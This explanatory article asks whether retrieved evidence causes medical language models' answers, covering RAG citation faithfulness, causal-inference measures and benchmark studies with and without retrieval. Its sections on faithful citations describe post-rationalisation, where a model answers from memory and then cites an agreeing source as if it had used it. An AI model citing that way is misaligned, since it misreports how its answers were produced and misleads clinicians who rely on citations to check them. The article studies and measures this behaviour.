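# Does retrieved evidence cause a medical language model's answer? Causal tests in the laboratory and in the clinic

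## How a medical language model uses evidence, and what a citation leaves open

A medical language model is a large language model that people use to answer questions about health. Large language models are programs that learn from a vast body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Some medical language models are general systems, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and others are products for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence in the United States. Many of the clinical products search the medical literature before they answer and cite what they find. The answer may have come from the cited paper, as readers naturally assume, or the model may have learned the same answer in training, in which case the paper agrees with the answer but did not produce it. Researchers need experiments to tell these cases apart, and different experiments to find out whether either kind of answer changes patients'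 care.

Clinicians have taken up these tools quickly. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% of physicians said they used AI for summaries of medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, which describes a JAMA study of about 950,000 US clinicians, OpenEvidence grew from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of the clinicians' questions were about clinical decisions.

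### What a model can answer without a source

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one. Training sets the numbers that govern this computation, called parameters or weights. The training text includes medical papers, and a model may be able to reproduce passages from some of them, but it cannot look them up on its own. Researchers call what a model can state without a source its parametric knowledge.

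A language model can produce a correct reference from what it learned in training, without retrieving a document. Qi and Pan (2026), in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, gave ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash no search tools and asked each for three key trials of a class of immunotherapy drugs in advanced lung cancer. ChatGPT got 24 of 24 checkable facts right, DeepSeek 51 of 53 and Gemini 30 of 30. All the sources the models cited were traceable, but none of the models named a specific clinical guideline.

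The same experiment illustrates the model prior, which is the answer or spread of answers a model gives before it sees any evidence. Qi and Pan asked each model the lung cancer question five times. ChatGPT listed the KEYNOTE-024 trial in all five runs but KEYNOTE-042 in only two, so its prior was more consistent for the first trial.

A model's correct answers can also come partly from prior knowledge, even when it seems to be relying on the text it was given. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether each of 250 published cancer trials had met its main goal. The models were right 96% to 97% of the time when given the title and abstract, and 79% to 88% of the time when given only the title. Given only the paper's digital object identifier, which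 contains almost no information about a trial's result, they scored 63% to 67%, while answering "positive" every time would have scored 58%. Titles sometimes give the result away, so the title-only score reflects both memory and reading. Even so, a correct answer about an abstract is weak evidence that the model needed the abstract.

### From search to cited answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for sources before the model writes its answer. OpenEvidence does this with a curated set of sources, according to *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations. The steps are easier to see in a research system, such as the one Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) built on Wikipedia in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A medical version would differ mainly in the documents it searches.

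They first cut the pages into chunks of 100 tokens, put the page's title at the head of each chunk and indexed the chunks. For each question, they retrieved 30 candidates with BM25, a formula that scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. A neural ranking model, ColBERT v2, then reordered the 30. They gave the top five and the question to Command-R+, a model that Cohere trained for this kind of work. Command-R+ predicted which of the five were relevant and which it should cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote one with them.

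Retrieved evidence is the text that such a search finds and places in the model's input. The search can influence the answer only through this text, so a decisive guideline ranked sixth has no effect if only the top five results are included. Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged, and each token of the answer depends on both the retrieved text and the parametric knowledge stored in those weights. The finished answer does not show how much each contributed.

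Systems also differ in when they attach citations. Wallat and colleagues describe some that write the answer first and then search for documents to cite, and others that retrieve documents, write the answer, and then run a separate search for citations. In both designs, the citations cannot serve as a record of what went into the answer. When a model writes its citations along with the answer, as Command-R+ does, they could reflect what it used, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

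Structured evidence, such as laboratory values, coded diagnoses or entries in a knowledge graph (a database of facts stored as links between things), also usually reaches the model as text in its prompt. For another part of their study, Qi and Pan wrote out the case of a 68-year-old man just home from hospital after heart failure. The prompt gave his ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, as 45%, and his eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter, as 62. Qi and Pan entered these values by hand, whereas a hospital system might fetch them from the electronic record, but the model receives a line of text either way. The cause of its answer is uncertain here too. A model might recommend a drug because of this man's ejection fraction, or because that drug commonly follows the words "heart failure" in its training text.

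### One dose, three questions

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a physician asks a RAG system for the highest safe daily dose of metformin, a diabetes drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. The patient's eGFR is 38, which the software adds from the record. The search returns a guideline passage that sets a limit of 1,000 mg a day for an eGFR between 30 and 44. The model answers 1,000 mg a day and cites the guideline. However, this limit also appeared many times in the model's training data, and the model would have given the same answer without the passage.

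Anyone can check whether a source supports a claim by reading the cited passage, and researchers often automate this check with a second model that judges whether one text implies another. A source can exist without supporting the claim. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence returned for 150 test questions and confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not test whether the references supported the platform's clinical claims.

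In the metformin case, reading alone cannot show whether the source caused the claim. The passage and the model's parametric knowledge would each have produced "1,000 mg" alone, which philosophers call overdetermination, and the answer looks the same whichever the model used. To learn more, someone has to intervene, for instance by changing the limit in the passage to 500 mg and asking again.

Whether the claim changed care depends on people as well as on the model. The physician may have already meant to prescribe 1,000 mg and looked it up for reassurance. She may instead have had 2,000 mg in mind and corrected it, though a pharmacist might have caught the higher dose without the model. Even a corrected prescription may not improve the patient's health. Whether the claim changed care is also a separate question from whether the retrieved evidence caused the claim, because a dose that came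 entirely from the model's memory can change a prescription just as much as one from the guideline.

The least evidence is available on how these models affect care. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out that the JAMA study describes use and cannot show whether the answers were right or changed what clinicians did. It adds that three of the study's authors came from OpenEvidence. Spichak, a correspondent for the publisher JMIR, reports a lack of independent evaluations and real-world data on whether such models improve patient outcomes.

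### Faithful and post-rationalised citations

Wallat and colleagues put support and causation together in one definition. Take a statement in the answer and the document it cites. The citation is faithful if

- the document is among those the system retrieved,
- the document supports the statement, and
- the document had a causal impact on the statement.

The middle condition alone is citation support, which Wallat and colleagues call correctness. All three conditions together make up citation faithfulness. Much earlier work uses "faithfulness" for support alone, so a high faithfulness score in a paper or product description may not measure whether the cited source caused the answer.

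Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's night-life. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model produces "Berlin" from parametric knowledge and then cites the first document because it agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The model may also cite the night-life document merely because it contains the word "Berlin", in which case the citation is both post-rationalised and wrong. A reader can spot this last case but can't distinguish the first two, because the answer and citation are the same in both.

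Wallat and colleagues' experiment on Command-R+ led them to think this is common. They acknowledge that the definition relies on "causal impact", which is abstract and which no single test captures. They propose conditions that a faithful citation should meet. For example, if someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, either the statement should change or the model should produce it differently, perhaps by relying on another document or on its memory. In the metformin case, an answer that stays at 1,000 mg after the edit therefore does not prove that the original citation was unfaithful, because the model may have used the passage the first time and its memory the second.

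### When the difference matters

A clinician who has opened and read the source for a single claim can reasonably argue that if the guideline and the answer both give 1,000 mg, the dose is right, however the model produced it. The model's process matters when she or her hospital relies on answers that nobody has checked against their sources.

Suppose the guideline committee lowers the limit to 500 mg. The new passage can be in the search index the next day, but the model's weights keep the old figure until someone retrains it. A system whose answers depend on the passage will switch to 500 mg, while one that post-rationalises will keep answering 1,000 mg. It may well cite the new guideline for that figure, since the passage still mentions metformin and the right range of kidney function. A hospital that tested both systems only on citation support before the revision would have rated them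 equally good. Retrieval is useful in medicine largely because it can keep answers up to date, and tests on questions where the model's prior already matches the guideline cannot show whether a system's answers will change when the guideline does.

If a retrieved passage contains a misprint, a model that follows the passage will repeat the error, while a model that keeps to what it learned in training protects the patient. Windisch and colleagues also rewrote their abstracts so that successful trials appeared to have failed and failed ones to have succeeded. The three models gave the answer in the falsified text 96% to 99% of the time. They had been instructed to classify each trial from the information provided, so they did that task correctly. This does not show that the same models would repeat a dangerous dose from a faulty guideline. But even when a citation correctly identifies the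 passage that caused an answer, the answer is bad advice if the passage is wrong.

The remedy for an error also depends on its cause. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a University of Wisconsin–Madison study in which OpenEvidence made mistakes in dosing a heart medication and answered a question on miscarriage management by summarizing research that did not apply. A wrong dose can come from a bad passage, from a good passage that the model misread, or from parametric knowledge that overrode the passage. Removing bad passages from the library helps only in the first case.

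A clinician may also use the citation to check the answer. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a physician's newsletter, divides this work into three checks: whether the sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them, whether the model interpreted them properly, and whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and fits the patient. He considers the first straightforward and doubts that anyone has time for the last. A correct but post-rationalised citation easily passes the first check, because the model chose it for agreeing with the answer. If another of the five retrieved passages gave a lower dose, selecting for agreement would pass it over, and a physician who opened only the cited passage would not learn of the disagreement. A faithful citation can also be one-sided, but it does show the physician something the answer was based on.

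The check is weakest on questions outside a clinician's own field, where she has the least knowledge to set against a plausible answer. Such questions made up between 35% and 88% of those in the JAMA study, depending on the specialty, Nonalgorithmic reports. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on the French-language site iamedicale, the editorial that JAMA printed with the study warned that a reference doesn't guarantee that the source has been interpreted soundly or that it fits the patient. Ashoo also cites a September 2026 experiment with simulated cases in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the false statements in medical text from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher.

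## What it means for evidence to cause an answer

The claim that the guideline passage caused the answer "1,000 mg" is partly a claim about what the model would have answered without the passage, which nobody observed. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have developed exact definitions for such claims, mostly for use with drugs, school programmes and lawsuits, and these need little change for language models. Under these definitions, a natural question such as how much of a model's accuracy comes from the evidence can have two correct answers, one of them ten times the other.

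### Two possible answers to one question

Much of this work starts from the potential outcomes framework, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, credits to Donald Rubin. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, Rubin (1974) wanted to specify what randomisation adds to a study. The framework takes a unit, such as a patient, and two conditions that someone could expose it to. The unit has one potential outcome under each condition, and the causal effect is the difference between the two outcomes.

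The unit can be one question put to a particular medical language model. Let Y(1) be 1 if the model answers correctly with the evidence in its input and 0 if not, and let Y(0) be its score without the evidence. The effect on this question is Y(1) − Y(0). It equals 1 if the evidence changed the answer from wrong to right, −1 if it changed the answer from right to wrong, and 0 if the answer was right both times or wrong both times.

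Nobody can observe the same unit's outcome under both conditions, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. A child who has spent a year on a new arithmetic course can't also spend that year on the old one. Holland describes two ways around the problem. A scientist can assume that the unit stays the same between two trials and that the first trial doesn't affect the second. Alternatively, a statistician can expose different units to the two conditions and estimate the average effect over the population, which works best with random assignment.

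Language models suit the scientist's approach unusually well. A researcher who has a copy of the weights can ask a question with the passage, then ask it again without the passage in a fresh session. The model retains nothing from the first trial, whereas a physician who has read the guideline can't deliberately forget it. It is less safe to assume that a commercial product stays the same between the two trials, because the company may update the model or the search index.

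In either approach, the researcher has to set the condition rather than just observe it. Pearl, a computer scientist, writes this as do(x) in *Causal inference in statistics*. He describes a system by equations that give each variable its value from others, and do(x) replaces one variable's equation with a constant. Suppose a hospital finds in its logs that answers are better when the search found a guideline than when it found none. Guidelines exist mostly for common conditions, which also appeared often in the model's training data, so the logged answers might differ just as much if the model had ignored every guideline. Switching the search on and off for the same questions removes this confounding.

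### Evidence compared with what

Holland stresses that a cause has an effect only relative to some other cause. "Without the evidence" can mean several things, and each gives a different estimand, the exact causal quantity a study sets out to measure. Three estimands matter most here:

- The effect of any retrieval compares the system with its search on and the same system with its search off.
- The effect of relevant text compares the retrieved passages with irrelevant passages of the same length and format.
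- The effect of one passage compares the full set of passages with the set that lacks this one.

Turning on retrieval gives the model more information, but it also makes the prompt longer, adds text that looks authoritative and often brings an instruction to cite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 70% with no passages, 66% with irrelevant ones and 74% with relevant ones. Retrieval as a whole then adds 4 points, while relevant passages score 8 points higher than irrelevant ones, because irrelevant passages lower the score by 4. A hospital deciding whether to pay for retrieval needs the comparison with no passages, while a researcher who wants to know whether the model uses what the passages contain needs the comparison with irrelevant ones.

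The effect of one passage depends on which others are present. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, Guo (2026) identifies the cause of an answer as the passage whose removal changes that answer. This works when only one passage contains the answer. If the search returns both a guideline and a review that repeats the guideline's dose limit, removing either one may change nothing, so by this test neither caused the answer, even though removing both could change it. Later methods for tracing answers to passages need a rule for crediting such duplicates.

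### Answers as distributions

Holland points out that someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on will conclude that the switch did it, but not if the light had already been flickering for no apparent reason. Most language models' answers also vary when the input stays the same, because the software picks each token at random according to the probabilities the model computes. For example, ChatGPT named a particular lung cancer trial in only two of Qi and Pan's five runs of the same question.

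Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without the passage a model answers 1,000 mg in 60% of runs, 2,000 mg in 30% and 500 mg in 10%. If adding the passage had no effect, one run with it and one without would give different doses 54% of the time. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the passage had an effect. The effect of the passage is the difference between two distributions of answers, and a researcher has to estimate both by running the model many times with the passage and many times without it. If the share of 1,000 mg answers rises to 90% with the passage, the passage has raised the probability of that answer by 30 percentage points.

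A researcher can instead set the software to always pick the most probable token, which removes most of the randomness but also hides part of the effect. In the example, the most probable dose is 1,000 mg with or without the passage, so the output would not change, even though the passage cut the rate of other doses from 40% to 10%. The measured effect also depends on what counts as the same answer. "1,000 mg daily" and "one gram a day" are the same dose in different words, so comparing the wording can show a large effect when the clinical advice is unchanged.

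### What an average hides

Suppose a researcher asks a model each of 100 questions with and without evidence, and records its most frequent answer in each condition. The counts below are invented.

| | Right without evidence | Wrong without evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with evidence | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Wrong with evidence | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 74% because the evidence corrects 10 answers and makes 6 others wrong. Some of the 20 answers that stay wrong may also change, from one wrong dose to another. A clinician would want to know about the 6, because a model that gives the right dose until it sees the evidence poses a different problem from one that gives a wrong dose either way.

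*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines three quantities that describe such a table better than the net gain does. The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. Ten of the 74 answers that were right with evidence would have been wrong without it, so the probability of necessity is 10/74, or about 14%. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that both were absent. Evidence would have corrected 10 of the 30 answers that were wrong without it, so the probability of sufficiency is 10/30, or about 33%. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the chance that the outcome occurs with the cause but not without it, which here is 10/100, or 10%.

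These percentages measure different things. If an auditor picks a correct answer at random from a system that uses retrieval, there is a 14% chance that the answer needed the evidence. A hospital can expect a search to correct a third of the answers that its model gets wrong without one.

Many studies publish only the two overall accuracies, here 74% with evidence and 70% without it. Tian and Pearl prove that, in a randomised comparison, these accuracies set limits on the share of questions that the evidence corrects. The share is at least the difference between the accuracies, and at most the accuracy with evidence or the error rate without it, whichever is smaller. In the example, the evidence could have corrected as few as 4 answers and spoiled none, or corrected all 30 errors and spoiled 26 good answers. The probability of necessity could therefore be as low as 5% or as high as 41%. The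 lower figures would be exact if evidence never spoiled an answer, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. This assumption is hard to defend for medical retrieval, because a search can return an outdated or irrelevant passage.

Running every question with and without the passage fills in the table, but part of the problem remains because the model's answers vary randomly between runs. In the metformin example, the model answered 1,000 mg in 60% of runs without the passage and 90% with it. We can't know whether a particular run with the passage would have gone wrong without it, because that run happened only once. Applied to this single question, Tian and Pearl's limits imply that between 33% and 44% of the correct answers given with the passage would have been wrong without it. More runs would give more precise estimates of the 60% and the 90% but would not narrow this range. *Bounding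 Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses the same three definitions and obtains tighter limits by adding what a researcher already knows about the causal structure.

### When either source would have been enough

The largest group in the table is the 64 questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the evidence. For these questions, the evidence may have been useless, for instance because the passage was off topic, or the evidence and the model's memory may each have been enough alone, which is called overdetermination. An ablation can't distinguish these explanations because the answer stays correct in both cases.

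Overdetermination looks paradoxical under one classic definition of a cause. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) quotes David Hume, who described a cause as something such that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". In an overdetermined case, removing either the passage or the memory alone would still leave the answer, so by Hume's test neither one caused it.

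Halpern and Pearl's own example has two arsonists who drop lit matches in a dry forest, where either match alone would burn it down. They want each match to count as a cause, and their definition of an actual cause has three conditions:

- The cause and the effect both occurred.
- Under some change to the other circumstances, the effect depends on the cause, and that change does not by itself disturb the process that led from the cause to the effect.
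- The cause contains nothing superfluous.

For the first match, the change is to suppose that the second arsonist never dropped his. The forest then burns with the first match but not without it, so the first match is a cause. By the same argument, so is the second. If the guideline passage and the model's memory take the place of the two matches, both are causes of "1,000 mg".

In a second version of the story, the forest burns only if both matches fall. A retrieval system can work the same way. Suppose the passage gives a limit for "biguanides" without naming metformin, and the model learned in training that metformin is a biguanide. The model needs both the passage and its memory to apply the limit to metformin. Removing either source changes the answer, so we could attribute the whole answer to either one.

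Post-rationalisation fits neither version, but it resembles another of Halpern and Pearl's cases, in which two fires advance on a house and one burns it down before the other arrives. The late fire would have burned the house down too, but it did not cause the damage. Similarly, a system might draft a dose from memory and use the passage only if it can't produce a draft. When memory supplies the dose, the passage, like the late fire, is not a cause. Halpern and Pearl's definition gives the same result, because removing the memory would make the system use the passage, which it did not do in the actual case.

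This system would give the same answers as one that draws on both sources at once. Each would answer 1,000 mg if it had the passage, the memory, or both, and would fail if it had neither. So even a complete set of tests that add and remove the two sources can't distinguish the two systems. Halpern and Pearl accept that what counts as a cause depends on the model of the situation, including which intermediate steps it contains. To show that a citation meets the third condition in Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation, that the document had a causal impact, a researcher may therefore need evidence about what happens inside the system, or at least a test in which the two sources disagree.

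### Dividing the credit

People often ask what share of a model's performance comes from retrieval. Suppose someone could switch the evidence and the memory on and off separately and test the model on the same 100 four-option questions each time. The accuracies below are invented, and two of them match the table above.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Without evidence | 25% | 70% |
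| With evidence | 65% | 74% |

With neither memory nor evidence, the model guesses and gets 25% of the questions right. Adding the evidence first raises accuracy by 40 points, to 65%. Adding it after the memory raises accuracy by 4 points, from 70% to 74%. Both figures are correct effects of the same evidence on the same questions. They differ because the sources overlap. Memory alone adds 45 points and evidence alone adds 40, but together they add only 49.

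In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a joint gain among cooperating players. A player's Shapley value is the average of what that player adds over every order in which the players could join. With two sources, there are two orders. The evidence adds 40 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, an average of 22. The memory adds 45 and 9, an average of 27. The two values sum to 49 points, the full improvement over guessing.

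The Shapley value gives each order equal weight by convention. Real models already have their memory when the search begins, so only one of the two orders happens in practice. A hospital that removes the search from this system will lose 4 points, not 22. The 40 points suggest how much the evidence could help on questions where the model's memory is no use. A report that gives only the Shapley value omits both the 4 and the 40, which are the figures someone could act on.

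Measuring accuracy with evidence alone would also help interpret the 64 questions that stayed right. If the evidence alone is enough for 65 questions, at least 29 of them must be among the 64, because only 36 questions are outside that group. For these, the evidence and the memory each led to a correct answer, though some of the answers would be lucky guesses. Without that measurement, the number of such questions could be anything from 0 to 64.

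### Why nobody can switch off the memory

The left-hand column of that table is the hard one to fill. A researcher can remove a passage by deleting it from the prompt, but can't delete a model's knowledge of metformin in the same way. That knowledge is stored in the same weights that let the model read English, compare an eGFR of 38 with a range of 30 to 44 and write a sentence, so clearing the weights would remove those abilities too. An instruction to use only the supplied passages adds text to the prompt but leaves the knowledge in place, and the model may not follow it fully.

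Researchers therefore look for questions that the model should not be able to answer from memory. They can invent a drug name, write a guideline passage about the imaginary drug and ask for the dose. A correct answer then has to come from the passage or from a guess. Researchers have to choose the name carefully, because many real drug names hint at the drug's class. Names ending in "-pril", for example, belong to a class of blood pressure medicines, so if the invented name has that ending, the model may give a typical dose for the class.

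Facts newer than the training data are more realistic. A guideline from last week can't be in the weights of a model whose training ended last year. But a new guideline often repeats most of the old one, so the model may guess a new limit from the old one. The questions also stop working as a test once developers train the next model on them.

A deeper weakness of both substitutes is that they measure the effect of evidence only when the model has learned no competing answer. Clinicians mostly ask about real drugs, for which the model has learned many. A model could follow every passage about an imaginary drug and still override a passage about metformin. Researchers who apply results from one kind of question to the other have to assume that the model uses both kinds of passage in the same way.

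### Treating the answer as a blend

One proposal avoids switching off the memory by assuming a formula for how it combines with the evidence. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *RePCS*, treat the model's output with retrieval as a weighted average of two distributions:

B = (1 − η) M + η Q

B gives the probability of each possible output when the passages are present, M gives the probabilities from the question alone, and Q gives those the model would produce if it attended only to the passages. The weight η (eta) runs from 0, where retrieval has no effect, to 1, where the passages completely override the model's memory. If M puts 10% on the right dose, Q puts 90% on it and η is one half, the model will give the right dose 50% of the time.

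Nobody can observe Q, so Le and colleagues do not estimate η. They run the model once with the passages and once without, and measure the gap between B and M with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the divergence falls below a threshold, they flag the answer as memorised. They set the threshold so that it flags about 5% of 500 questions whose answers are newer than the training data.

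Le and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 questions about wireless networks with three older models, CodeGen, Toolformer and InstructGPT. Half of the questions had answers in an existing database, which stood in for memorised material, and half needed new measurements. When they compared one question from each half, the score ranked the pair correctly about 92% of the time. At a threshold that caught 95% of the "memorised" questions, it also flagged 36% of those that needed new measurements. The labels record where an answer was available, not which source the model used, so the experiment tests whether the method can sort questions but not whether its scores show what caused an answer.

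The formula is a weighted average, so its result must lie between the two values it averages. In the biguanide example, the model might give the right dose 10% of the time from memory alone, 10% from the passage alone and 90% from both. The formula gives 10% for any η, so it fails when the answer requires combining the two sources. The invented accuracies in the previous table show a milder problem. With one η for all questions, accuracy with both sources would have to fall between 65% and 70%, but it was 74%. The formula can fit this result only if η varies between questions, with more weight on the evidence where it is more reliable than memory.

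Even where the formula holds, two runs are not enough to determine η. Suppose the probability of a dose rises from 10% without the passage to 40% with it. This fits an η of one third if the passage alone would have given the dose a probability of 100%, or an η of one half if it would have given 70%. When memory and the passage would give the same probabilities, every η fits and the divergence is zero. The method then flags the answer as memorised, although the model may have taken it from the passage.

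Le and colleagues' theorem linking a small η to a small divergence is false in general. It states that for η up to one half, the divergence is at most η²/(2(1 − η)). If the model's memory gives a dose a 1% probability, the passage alone gives it 100%, and η is 0.1, the blended probability is 10.9%. The divergence is then about 0.167, but the theorem's upper limit is 0.0056. The proof assumes a limit on how far Q can be from M, and a passage breaks that limit when it strongly favors an answer to which the model's memory gives little probability. The score is a useful measure of how much retrieval changed the output, but it doesn't measure how heavily the model relied on the evidence.

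### Effects that pass through an intermediate step

Evidence in a clinic can affect a prescription in two ways. It may change the model's answer, which the physician then follows, or the physician may open the cited passage and act on it directly. The first is called mediation, because the effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case the model's answer. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the standard definitions.

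Let Z(1) be the answer the model writes with the evidence and Z(0) the answer it writes without. Let Y(x, z) be 1 if the physician prescribes the right dose when she can see the passage (x = 1) or can't (x = 0) and the model has given her answer z. Averaged over many cases,

- the total effect is Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0)),
- the controlled direct effect is Y(1, z) − Y(0, z), with everyone given the same kind of answer z,
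- the natural direct effect is Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(0)), and
- the natural indirect effect is Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0)).

Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a drug that works only when taken with aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on the drug. The drug's natural direct effect is its effect when his aspirin stays at the level he would take without the drug. He would take none, so this effect is zero. If he gets aspirin whether or not he takes the drug, the drug works, so its controlled direct effect at that aspirin level is not zero.

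The natural direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that physicians choose the right dose in 50% of cases with neither the passage nor an answer based on it, in 80% with the passage alone, in 85% with the evidence-based answer alone and in 90% with both. The direct effect is 30 points and the indirect effect is 35, but the total is only 40. The two effects overlap, as before, because a physician who has read the passage gains little from an answer that repeats it. Pearl proves that the total equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from evidence to no evidence. Here that reverse effect is 80 − 90 = −10 points, so the total is 30 − (−10) = 40. The direct and indirect effects do add up to the total in linear systems, where one route's contribution doesn't depend on the other.

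Natural effects combine an outcome under one condition with an intermediate step from the other, and the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that some such combinations cannot be observed in any physical experiment. In Pearl's aspirin example, a researcher would have to know how much aspirin a patient would have taken under the treatment he did not get. The textbook presents an alternative view that keeps only the controlled direct effect, which leaves no indirect effect to report.

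This objection is much weaker for a model's answer. A researcher can generate answers with and without the passage before the physician arrives, then show her the passage beside the answer that the model wrote without it. The difficulty returns one step later, when the intermediate step is the physician's own decision and the outcome is the patient's recovery, because nobody can have her make the same decision afresh for the same patient. Pearl proves that researchers can still estimate the natural effects from experiments if, among cases alike on measured characteristics, no hidden factor influences both the decision and the outcome. Severity of illness is an obvious candidate, because sicker patients get different prescriptions and recover less often, and medical records capture severity only in part.

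## Benchmark comparisons with and without retrieval

The most common experiment on medical retrieval compares one model's scores on the same test questions with and without retrieval. The difference is the average effect of the whole retrieval setup on the score for that model, search method, document collection and set of questions. As in the earlier example of 100 questions, this average combines the answers that retrieval corrected with those it made wrong, and it doesn't show whether any one answer came from a passage.

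### From large gains to small ones

In 2024, Xiong and colleagues released MedRAG, a toolkit for building medical retrieval systems, and MIRAGE, a benchmark of five multiple-choice question sets. According to *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026), Xiong's team tested 41 combinations of document collection, search method and model. Retrieval raised accuracy by up to 18% over chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step without documents. This was the best of many results, and the models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama2-70B, are now several generations old.

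Nourbakhsh and colleagues repeated the comparison with five models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used ten sets of questions, four search methods and four collections: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, and two archives of questions and answers from health and general advice websites. The model received the five top-ranked documents from the search.

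Answers in the seven sets with open-ended questions were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording follows a reference answer. Averaged over the seven sets, the largest gain from retrieval for any model with any collection was 1.18 points out of 100. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.8% without retrieval to between 77.3% and 80.9% with it, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-70B scored 86.4% without retrieval and between 82.3% and 86.9% with it.

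BioASQ was an exception. Experts base its questions on the PubMed literature, so PubMed abstracts were likely to contain the answers. Retrieving them raised Llama-3.1-8B's ROUGE-L score from 21.65 to 27.43. However, ROUGE-L is based on matching words, so the model may have gained some of these points by borrowing phrases from the abstracts.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the models' limited ability to use evidence, partly because expert and lay collections gave similar results. Their comparison can't establish this, because scores would also stay flat if the passages rarely contained the necessary fact or if the model already knew it. Telling these explanations apart requires reading the passages.

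### What the search returned

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had medical experts do this reading. The study, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, used 100 questions patients had asked on an online consultation service and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval, producing 800 answers. With retrieval, the models received 16 passages from a library of PubMed articles, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. The latest version of the paper also includes models from 2026.

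The team also compiled 1,924 "must-have statements", each a single fact that an adequate answer must include. Clinicians had already marked these facts in the reference answers to the patients' questions, and GPT-4o extracted them from expert explanations of the exam questions. Nine medical students and nine residents or clinical fellows then made 80,482 judgments about the passages, citations and answers.

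Only 21.8% of the passages contained any of the must-have facts for their question. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 retrieved passages contained any. Together, the passages supported 40.7% of the must-have facts. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of this material in its answer.

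Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as factual only if every statement they checked in it was correct. The share of factual answers fell from 68.0% without retrieval to 62.0% with it for GPT-4o, and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share of individual statements that were correct fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama, and the share of must-have facts that the answers included fell by 0.3 and 5.3 points, respectively.

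The annotators saw the four answers to each question in random order, without their reference lists, so they couldn't easily tell which ones had used retrieval. But they agreed only moderately about factuality. GPT-4o's 6-point fall is a net change of 12 answers out of 200, and some of that change could be due to chance.

### Effects and associations in the same study

Kim and colleagues turned retrieval on or off themselves, so these differences estimate its effects. They also compared statements within the answers written with retrieval, but those comparisons are observational because the researchers did not control whether a model cited a relevant passage. Llama's statements were correct 94.0% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 85.3% of the time when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%.

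Well-studied topics tend to have both relevant passages in the library and correct answers in the model's memory, so a link between relevant passages and correct statements doesn't show that the passages made the statements correct. The earlier example of a hospital's logs had the same confounding. It seems to matter in the team's data too. Even without retrieval, Llama included 52% of the must-have facts that the search would have supported and only 47% of the others. For GPT-4o, the shares were about 63% and 58%.

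The same data also allow a stronger comparison, because the search finishes before the model starts writing, so the answer can't influence which facts the retrieved passages support. For the unsupported facts, turning retrieval on lowered Llama's coverage from 46.7% to 39.4% and GPT-4o's from 58.1% to 56.4%. Llama apparently left out facts it would otherwise have stated from memory.

Kim and colleagues split the supported facts further by whether the model cited a supporting passage. Llama's coverage rose from 51.9% to 57.1% for facts whose passage it cited and fell from 52.0% to 50.7% for the rest. This split is less reliable evidence of cause because the citation is part of the answer, and a model that includes a fact for any reason is more likely to cite a source for it. Kim and colleagues describe these results as associations and note that they did not assess whether the models used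 the sources they cited.

### A better search, tested on nine models

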